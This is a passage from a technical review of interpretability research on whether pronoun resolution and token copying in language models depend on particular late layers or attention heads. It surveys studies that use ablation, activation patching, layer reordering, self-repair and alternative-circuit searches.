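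They studied six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components in that top 10% for at least half the prompts.

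Two approximations replaced patching every component separately, which would have taken too long. Edge attribution patching multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that component affects the answer. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that traces credit for the answer back through the layers.

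They then zeroed each circuit and tested all six tasks on 200 new prompts. Their measure of specificity is

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

A gap near zero means that the other tasks' circuits are just as important to the task as its own. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and whole MLP blocks:

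| Parts of the circuit | Method | Specificity gap | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Edge attribution patching | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | Edge attribution patching | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

The last column measures consistency, the extent to which the same parts matter from one prompt to the next. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are much more specific but few of their neurons recur across prompts. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on IOI.

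For most circuits, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing the same number of random components of the same types, so these circuits would have passed an ordinary test of necessity, as the 11 heads in OLMo-2-1B did.

#### Why the dual-route result looks so different

The large share of MLP blocks is probably one reason for the low specificity. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with edge attribution patching in the two Gemma models. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three heads. Zeroing whole MLP blocks is likely to damage almost anything the model does. Feucht and colleagues removed only heads, which they ranked with two tests designed to separate one kind of copying from another.

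Floor effects may also matter. If removing any of the six circuits brings a task close to its lowest possible accuracy, the gap will be small even if removing the task's own circuit does more damage internally.

But Li and Subramani also tested the parts that belong to one task's circuit and not another's. If the shared MLP blocks were masking a task-specific mechanism, ablating these parts should mainly harm their own task. This happened for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, including IOI, ablating these parts harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

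The choice of method also affects which circuit is found. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared parts. With edge attribution patching alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits found with one method for different tasks can therefore be more similar than circuits found with different methods for the same task.

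I think the two studies are compatible, because a model can have specialised heads even if its most important components serve almost every task. But the results make it risky to infer that a component is specific to coreference just because it is part of a coreference circuit.

### The missing comparison

Several studies come close to testing both behaviours. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) examines reflexive pronouns, such as "herself". In GPT-2 small, removing part of the attention block in layer 6 lowered performance more than removing the corresponding part of any other block. In GPT-2 medium, the attention block in layer 7 mattered most. Removing random parts of the same size did not lower performance. These layers are in the middle of the smaller model and the first third of the larger one, so the results don't concern late layers.

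Layer 6 of GPT-2 small also contains one of the model's five strongest induction heads, assuming the studies number the layers in the same way. Removing the part of the block used for reflexive pronouns might therefore damage copying, and a test on random repeats would show whether it does. Wang found a large effect on random repeats but did not test pronouns.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) compared heads in six-layer models with about 29 million parameters, trained on school materials. In a version that limited communication between heads, one head in the last third of the model attended most strongly to the correct antecedent in 48.3% of cases. In the ordinary version, several heads each did so in 25% to 30% of cases. This suggests that a model's design affects how easily researchers can isolate coreference, but attention alone doesn't show which heads the model needs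 for it.

The missing test may give unclear results in ordinary models because other heads take over from the ablated ones. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) reports that ablating a head identified as critical for capitalisation barely changed a model's behaviour. Kerce proposes training each layer directly against the correct answer, along with other design changes, so that ablations have clearer effects.

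Qwen3-1.7B would be a good model for a direct comparison, because Dang and colleagues have already found two heads in layer 23 that help it choose "them". Researchers could remove those heads, and separately remove the late heads that contribute most to copying random tokens. After each ablation, they would measure the induction gain and the logit difference between "them" and "her" on pronoun texts that the induction rule can't solve. They would also need to remove random heads from the same layers as a control, and try several sizes of ablation in case one behaviour is more fragile.

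If removing each group of heads mainly affected its own behaviour, that would be a double dissociation within the late layers. If both behaviours failed together, they could share heads, or the removal could have damaged the model generally. The loss on unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations. If neither behaviour failed, they might not depend on those heads, or other heads might have replaced them.

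## What happens when a whole layer is removed, swapped or patched?

Removing any one middle layer does little harm to most language models, but removing the first makes them fail badly. Removing layers one at a time therefore reveals little about where a behaviour happens. Patching is more informative. It shows that in many look-up tasks, a model has determined what to look up by about the middle of the network and retrieves the answer in the layers that follow. The first of these steps usually finishes earlier when the task is to copy random strings. None of these experiments used pronouns, so they provide only indirect evidence about coreference.

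### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | The layer adds nothing to the residual stream | Whether the model can manage without the layer |
| Replacement | A copy of another layer runs in its place | Whether the other layer can do the same job |
| Interchange | Two layers run in each other's positions | Whether their order matters |
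| Residual-stream patching | The vector at one position and depth comes from another text | What the model has worked out there by that depth |

Skipping is zero ablation of a whole layer. To see how replacement and interchange differ, take two neighbouring layers. Let x be the residual stream before them, and let g₁ and g₂ be what each layer adds:

normal order: x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

first layer skipped: x + g₂(x)

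first layer replaced with the second: x + g₂(x) + g₂(x + g₂(x))

layers interchanged: x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x))

If neither layer uses what the other writes, interchanging them changes nothing, because their outputs add up to the same sum in either order. Two layers can therefore pass the interchange test even if they do completely different things. Replacing the first layer with a copy of the second, however, loses g₁ and adds g₂ twice.

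The order of two layers matters when the second depends on the first. In GPT-2 small, an induction head in layer 5 uses the output of a previous-token head in layer 4, so swapping these layers would break that connection.

Many of these studies measure damage on ordinary text. They use perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, or KL divergence, which compares the original model's probabilities P with the altered model's probabilities Q:

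KL = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

Either measure can miss the loss of a particular behaviour. For example, Wang's ablation of five induction heads removed most of the induction gain but barely affected performance on ordinary text.

### Skipping and reordering layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping did less damage than deleting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that deleting any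 layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

Lad and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as tentative, that models process text in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next build up information about them. From about halfway, the model turns this information into predictions, and the last layers sharpen those predictions by suppressing unlikely tokens. If they are right, almost every prediction depends on the last layers, so damaging those layers could harm both induction and coreference even if the two behaviours share no specialised heads.

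Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, intervened on many middle layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one did by far the most harm, quickly reducing performance to the level of guessing. Skipping them did less harm, running them in reverse order did less still, and running them in random order did the least. The middle layers therefore seem to do different jobs but can often use each other's output in an unfamiliar order. This fits the case above, where two layers pass the interchange test but fail the replacement test.

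In Sun and colleagues' experiments, performance fell less steeply on WinoGrande than on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They conclude that mathematical reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. But some of the difference could come from the form of the tests, because GSM8K requires a written solution in which one wrong step can spoil the answer, while WinoGrande requires only a choice between two options.

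### When two procedures disagree about a layer

Whether a layer looks redundant depends on the procedure used to test it. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that, of all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium, layers 4 and 5 were the best substitutes for each other, with a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats in the worse direction. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, or 0.05 nats of loss. But merging the two layers by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%, or about 2 nats. Garcia argues that the layers do similar work with different weights, so averaging the weights destroys both versions.

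Garcia also used the replacement and interchange tests to choose layers to delete from larger models. The table shows the result of deleting the three layers that each test marked as safest:

| Model | Chosen by interchange | Rise in perplexity | Chosen by replacement | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 36 layers | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |

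In Qwen3-8B, deleting the three late layers selected by the replacement test did almost five times as much damage as deleting the middle layers selected by interchange. The interchange selection came from a version of the method that keeps the deleted layers close together. Spreading them out raised perplexity by 15.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting three late layers did about as much damage as deleting three much earlier ones. Late layers therefore aren't consistently more or less important to general prediction, and one procedure on one model is a poor basis for calling a layer redundant.

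The gap between the replacement and interchange results grew during training, though not steadily. At the start, replacement produced an average KL divergence about 0.03 nats higher than interchange in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. By the end, the difference was 0.26 nats in Pythia-410M and 0.40 nats in Pythia-1.4B. Training seems to give layers different functions while leaving the order of neighbouring layers somewhat flexible.

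These experiments did not measure copying, but Garcia ran four benchmarks on Qwen3-8B after deleting the layer that was safest to remove according to interchange. The deletion raised perplexity by only 2.5%, but the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on LAMBADA, where it has to predict the last word of a passage. It lost about 4% on each of two multiple-choice tests, and the average over all four benchmarks implies that WinoGrande accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter for reference, because random guessing on WinoGrande scores 50%. The LAMBADA result shows that accuracy on one kind of prediction can fall sharply even when perplexity rises only slightly.

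### Does retrieval depend on the early layers?

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted one layer at a time and compared the effects on different tasks. One task was key-value retrieval, where the model has to find the value paired with a given key. This is close to copying, since the key and its value appeared together earlier.

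Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 80 percentage points of accuracy on this task when one of its first few layers was removed, but almost none when any later layer was. On GSM8K, however, removing certain middle or late layers sharply reduced accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important, and the largest drops exceeded 50 points. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval is concentrated in shallow layers and that reasoning depends on middle and deep ones.

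The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because models need their first layers for almost everything, not just for retrieval.

The comparison also changes the scoring method along with the task. Song and colleagues scored key-value retrieval by the probability of the answer, but had the models write out solutions for GSM8K. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their results depended on the scoring method. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but the middle and later layers also mattered when the same models had to write an answer. Scoring both tasks in both ways would show how much of the contrast between retrieval and reasoning remains when the scoring method is the same.

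The pattern also varied between models. Removing some middle layers, particularly 8 and 10, made the older LLaMA-1 7B less accurate at key-value retrieval. Removing single heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, so even in this model no single head was responsible for most of the retrieval. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate a reasoning model was more accurate on GSM8K and slightly less sensitive to the loss of deep layers. Its early and middle layers were still important, which weakens the case for a simple link between reasoning and late layers.

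### Damaging copying four layers at a time

Deleting a layer removes everything it contributes. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes a more selective intervention on "dark" directions in the residual stream, which the unembedding hardly reads. A layer can use these directions to pass information to later layers with little direct effect on the logits. The researchers swapped the dark part of the activations in four consecutive layers at a time, then tested the model on repeated random tokens.

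In Qwen3-8B, this swap cut copying accuracy nearly to zero when the four-layer block started anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20. Swapping a matched set of directions that the unembedding reads more strongly left copying largely intact. After the first swap, the model still predicted ordinary text better than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B in most cases, so the loss of copying was not simply a general collapse.

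These interventions cover layers 4 to 23 of 36, so copying can fail even when the late layers are undamaged. Interventions in later layers also impaired copying, but generally less, and by an amount that varied between models. Dahiya and Blondin saw a similar weakening in the name task. The late layers could still contribute to copying, because the earlier interventions damage the information they receive.

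### Transplanting a question into another story

Patching can separate the layers that process a request from those that retrieve the answer. Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, did this in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks include answering questions about a story, translating, recalling facts and completing pairs of random strings. In each task, any request can go with any context, so the researchers could combine a question from one prompt with a story from another.

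Suppose the first prompt is a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city. The second is a story about Michael in Cusco and asks for the main character's name. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into a run on the second. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the answer depends on the depth of the patch:

| Depth of the patch | Answer | What the copied vector contributes |
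|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Michael | Nothing that changes the answer |
| Layer 16 | Cusco | The request for a city |
| After layer 27 | Valencia | The answer to the first prompt |

The middle row is the important one. When patched at this depth, the model answered the transplanted question as accurately as it normally answers questions. The copied vector comes from a story about Valencia, so it can't contain "Cusco". The vector must carry the request instead, and the layers after 16 must retrieve the city from the second story.

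Variengien and Winsor tested only model-task pairs where the unpatched model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these 106 pairs, the answer to the transplanted request reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally assigns to a correct answer. The effect also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector represents more than the wording or position of the question.

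The request arrives at the last token quite suddenly, between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think the model processes much of the request earlier, at the tokens of the question, and that attention then moves the result to the last token. A sharp change at one layer can therefore mark where information arrives rather than where the model computes it.

They attribute retrieval to "late layers", but these begin before the last third of the network. In question answering, transplanting the request worked at roughly 40% to 80% of the network's depth. In Pythia-2.8B, retrieval starts around the middle and is mostly finished by layer 27, so it spans parts of the middle and last thirds. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' results, because deleting any one layer may do little harm if several later layers can help retrieve an answer.

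#### The same depth but different heads

The division between request and retrieval is much less clear at the level of attention heads. In a closer study of Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor listed the components that contributed more than 3% of the effect on the answer. On average, only 18% of these were the same for two different prompts. When they repeated the measurement on the same prompts, the overlap was 73% to 83%, so noise explains little of the difference.

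One head in layer 20 contributed directly when the answer was "Valencia", but not when it was another city. A pronoun study that uses only a few names could therefore find heads that matter mainly for those names.

Attention did not explain the whole effect either. Variengien and Winsor transplanted a question about the main character's name into prompts that asked for the season, and the model gave the right name an average probability of 0.69. When they instead forced every head to attend to the story as it would for the name question, the probability was only 0.14. The late MLP blocks also contributed less than they did on an ordinary prompt with the name question, which suggests that they depend on the question as well as the information that the heads retrieve.

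#### What this implies for copying and reference

The copying task uses ten pairs of random strings, such as "wFCJI:CCwti", repeated in different orders. The prompt ends with "wFCJI:", and the model has to predict the start of the paired string, "CCwti". Every pair contains a colon, so the model has to bring information about "wFCJI" to the final colon before it can find the right pair.

In most models, the request had its strongest effect at an earlier layer in this task than in the others. The patch also began to affect the answer, and came to determine it, at earlier layers. Copying may therefore finish sooner than other kinds of retrieval. Llama 2 70B was an exception, with the strongest effect around layers 39 to 43 of 80 in every task.

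Transplanting the request worked less well for copying in large models. Variengien and Winsor suggest, but did not test, that several sets of heads do the copying in parallel at overlapping depths, so no single layer separates the request from the retrieval. The separation is even less clear in ordinary induction, because the request is just the current token, which is in the residual stream from the start.

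The questions about a story's main character come closest to testing coreference. The Cusco story calls its hero "the person" and "an architect" before giving the name Michael, and a reader has to connect these descriptions to the name. But Michael is the only person named, so a model could answer by finding any person's name in the story.

The same method could test pronouns more directly. In the password text, the vector at "thanked" might encode only that the next word refers to the person Anna thanked, or it might already include Peter's gender. If researchers patched this vector into a story where Anna thanks Clara, the answer should change from "her" to "him" only if the vector included Peter's gender. Repeating the patch at different layers would show the depth at which information about the antecedent reaches the final token. To compare pronouns with copying, researchers would need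 the same measurement for copying in the same model.

### Models that reuse their layers

The depth at which a model copies also depends on how its layers were added. Kapl and colleagues traced induction heads in a 3-billion-parameter model that was grown by duplication from four layers to 36, four layers at a time. The 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training came from only four heads in the original network, and ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

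The copies appear in layers separated by multiples of four, starting early in the network and continuing into later layers. In the looped model, strong induction heads recur each time the shared block runs. Induction heads in the ordinary model are not regularly spaced. Some induction heads are therefore in later layers because training copied them there, not because induction needs a late layer.

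The models also differ in how much they rely on these heads, even though they have the same effective depth. When Kapl and colleagues ablated the 9% of heads with the highest induction scores, the damage to next-token prediction grew with the length of the preceding text. In the grown and looped models, it eventually exceeded the damage from ablating the same number of function-vector heads, while in the ordinary model the function-vector heads remained more important. These measurements concern ordinary text, not exact copying.

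Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that grown and looped models used their late layers more than ordinary ones. In one test, they gave the models assignments such as "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?" and read off an answer at each depth. The ordinary model's accuracy levelled off earlier, while the grown and looped models kept improving in later layers.

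How a model loops its layers also affects how well it tolerates reordering them. A model that ran the same four layers six times lost much more accuracy after a single swap than an ordinary or grown model did. Giving a looped model separate layers at the beginning and end restored most of this robustness.

Repeating a block of four middle layers at inference time improved the grown models' accuracy at copying words by up to a factor of two, even though they were never trained with such repetition. One extra pass gave the largest improvement, and more than two often made accuracy worse. The ordinary model rarely benefited. Extra computation in the middle of the network can therefore improve copying without any change to the late layers, but whether it does depends on how the model was trained.

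### Which behaviours did these studies test?

Tests that use random strings or repeated words measure copying. The tests that come closest to testing reference are WinoGrande, questions about a main character, and tasks where one variable takes the value of another. Only WinoGrande requires the model to choose between two possible antecedents.

| Study | Copying | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | No | No |
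| *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | WinoGrande |
| Garcia | No | WinoGrande, as a secondary check |
| Song and colleagues | Key-value retrieval, which is similar | No |
| *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* | Repeated random tokens | No |
| Variengien and Winsor | Pairs of random strings | Questions about a main character, but no pronouns |
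| Kapl and colleagues, on learning from context | Attention on random repeats, but no ablation test of copying | No |
| Kapl and colleagues, on growing and looping | Copying words | Variable assignment, but no pronouns |

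## Why is it hard to credit one layer with a behaviour?

The damage from removing a layer understates its contribution if other layers can do part of the same job. The amount of damage also depends on what replaces the layer's output. A search for the components behind a behaviour may find only one of several sets that can produce it.

### Two layers that share a job

Suppose a model's logit for "him" is 4 higher than its logit for "her", and two layers, A and B, produce all of this difference. The difference is 3 with either layer alone and 0 with neither. Removing just one layer therefore reduces it by only 1. The two single removals add up to 2, which accounts for only half of the original difference.

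Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up the whole margin. They add the layers one at a time in every possible order and average what each layer adds. Layer A adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second:

Shapley value of A = (3 + 1) / 2 = 2

B also gets 2, so the values add up to 4. But they hide how the layers work together, because very different arrangements give the same values:

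| Arrangement | Margin with A alone | Margin with B alone | Margin with both | Cost of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly redundant | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley values alone don't show whether the model would still work without a given layer. To find that out, researchers have to remove layers in combination, and a model with 28 layers has about 268 million combinations.

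Real models can be more redundant than this example. GPT-2 medium has spare induction heads, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-2 small. The experiment cut three connections during the IOI task: from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to attention head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. Cutting any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%, so the damaged model usually preferred the wrong name. Someone who cut one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The result is odd because the three connections form a single path, so cutting one should block it as completely as cutting two.

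### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Now suppose that B comes after A in the network. In the intact model, A adds 3 to the margin and B adds 1. If someone removes A, B adds 3 instead. A's direct effect is the 3 it adds itself, but its total effect is only 1, because that is all the model loses without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

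self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

A's contribution is therefore 3, 1 or 2, depending on whether one reports its direct effect, its total effect or its Shapley value.

*The Hydra Effect* compares direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, removing a layer did less harm than its direct effect suggested, even though later layers also lost input they relied on. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 added more to the answer. Late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

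The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. This figure measures predictability, not how much of the damage later layers repaired. At middle layers, they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP blocks lowering the answer's logit less, rather than from another attention block taking over.

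The paper separates these two possibilities with a small formula, in which x is what an early component adds and f is what a later component adds in response:

output = x + f

In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is zero whether or not x is present. In self-repair, f is zero while x is intact and equals the missing amount when x is removed. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from the total effect.

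Rushing and Nanda examined single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. In several families of models, later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads, especially heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda doubt there is a single explanation. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it.

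Some self-repair needs no response from other heads or MLP blocks. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda think rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The logit difference between "him" and "her" has the same problem, because the scale multiplies it too.

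Rescaling can hide damage even in the last layer, where no later layer can compensate for it. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head in the last layer sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head itself had been raising that logit.

### Does the compensation begin with the ablation?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many of the later components involved in "self-repair" counteract the earlier component all along, in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal only removes the counteraction. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that they start to compensate when something fails.

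Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, each described as a dose, λ. A neuron has its ordinary value for the statement at λ = 1, its value for the twin at λ = −1, and the midpoint between them at λ = 0.

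At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. The contribution, E, followed an approximately straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the contribution at the halfway point, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. In the intact model, the neuron therefore lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 1.06 logits. When the core no longer distinguishes true from false, the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.33. An ablation study would count this difference as 0.73 logits of repair, although the neuron is not doing anything new.

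The researchers selected only neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of these, and 68 of the 81 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16, which pass on the core's signal. Because of how the components were selected, these proportions may not hold for a typical component.

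Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small by altering the signal from two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Of the ten later heads in the published circuit that this could affect, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. This suggests that much of the apparent repair comes from L10H7 suppressing the answer less, rather than from backup heads copying it more.

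One exception, head L11H10, responded linearly only once the researchers also controlled L10H7. One compensating head can therefore hide how another responds.

A component that stayed idle until something broke would show a flat response followed by a rise, but most of these components do not. The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker. On doses held out of the fit, a straight line explained 65% to 91% of the variance, but a quadratic curve and interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted the responses better. The main experiment also covered only one kind of question. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response there, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because the experiment swapped a neuron's value rather than ablating a head.

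Even if the dose account is right, removing a component doesn't measure its contribution. But performance may then drop only slightly because an opposing mechanism weakens, even if the model has no backup mechanism.

### When ablation methods disagree

Doses also help explain why different ablations of the same component can give different results. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false twin. Replacing the 3 with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 and removes the information that distinguishes the two statements. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the false statement's dose of −1, so it adds exaggerated evidence for "false" instead of just removing the evidence for "true".

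Mean ablation can also overshoot. In the IOI experiment, it pushed L9H6 outside the range between its values on the two matched prompts in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

The choice of ablation method can greatly change how important a component appears. A single forum post describes a small induction experiment on one model, Gemma 2 2B. It examined a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that responded to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, which made the head look like its main source. Replacing the head's output with its average instead raised the activity by 7%. The experiment covered only one layer and did not include resample ablation, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

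Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar disagreement using more controls. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

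The neurons' values hardly changed between questions. The model evidently depends on the constant signal they supply, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular country. The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this. In a pronoun study, zeroing a late layer could likewise remove a constant signal that the model needs for any answer. A better test of whether the layer carries information about the antecedent would be to replace its output with its output on a text that has a different antecedent.

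### Different circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. They first searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the circuits they had already found.

One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

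Circuits with different connections can still use many of the same heads and MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues found much more overlap in these components than in the connections between them, so the low overlap in connections does not show that IOI can run in entirely different layers.

Some of the variety among circuits comes from defining success loosely, which lets more of them qualify. With another search method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

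The smallest circuit contained only the three connections through L10H7, yet it chose the right name 86.7% of the time. L10H7 may attend to the whole text when it lacks the input that normally directs its attention. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. If so, the circuit works by a shortcut that may have little to do with how the intact model chooses a name.

#### What the theorem assumes

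Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. It depends on four main assumptions:

- Components add their outputs to the residual stream without any rescaling, and a removed component adds a fixed value, normally zero.
- The combined effect of a set of components on the logits is close to the sum of their separate effects.
- The full model's top answer leads every other answer by at least γ on every prompt, and reducing the model to a circuit changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2. The top answer then can't change.
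- Two sets of components exist that overlap little and have nearly the same summed effect.

The last assumption is close to the conclusion, so the proof includes a counting argument meant to establish it. The argument divides the possible values of each logit into small intervals. If there are more circuits than combinations of intervals, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination and so produce nearly the same logits. With enough circuits, some such pair must also have little overlap.

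This argument works for only a small number of logits in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The model's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, the components used in the proof, have about 10⁴⁷ possible subsets. If each logit's range is divided into ten intervals, 47 logits give 10⁴⁷ combinations. The two names' logits on 24 prompts, 48 in total, would therefore be enough to remove the guarantee, although suitable circuits could still exist.

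Counting also shows only that two circuits give the same answer, which could be wrong. They match the full model because of the assumption about δ. The theorem suggests how different circuits could arise, but the searches are better evidence that they exist.

#### Alternatives within a small group

Yavuz tested every possible subset of a selected group of neurons on two-step questions. One question required the model to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before reaching the final answer, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the question about the main character into the two-step question usually made the model answer "Simba" instead.

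For this question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. Among the questions on which the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make the model prefer the intermediate answer on 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B, and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B. Altering only the full group would have shown that these neurons can change the answer, but not that most of them were unnecessary.

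### Many circuits but one mechanism?

Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a form of induction. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model has to predict the target.

Researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from different frequency ranges. Even two searches within the same range shared only about 39% to 80% of their connections, depending on the model. Circuits for different ranges overlapped slightly less, but further tests suggested that the models copy rare and common words by the same mechanism. Connections selected for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared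 by most of the ranges preserved at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The method distinguished them. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from many interchangeable versions of one copying mechanism. They did not test whether the mechanisms differ between token positions or between features inside a component.

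This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not penalise shared connections, so their method did not steer the searches away from a common core, and other sets of connections could also work even if such a core exists. The two groups disagree mainly about whether circuits with different wiring count as different mechanisms. On either view, finding a circuit that passes through a late layer doesn't show that the behaviour requires that layer.

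The way researchers score a circuit can also make it look more complete than it is. If they keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, information can flow along connections that the search did not select. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Several mechanisms within one task

A task may also combine examples that a model handles differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created several versions of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each version and tested whether it worked about as well as the other version's own circuit. The table counts the pairs of versions across three models:

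| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
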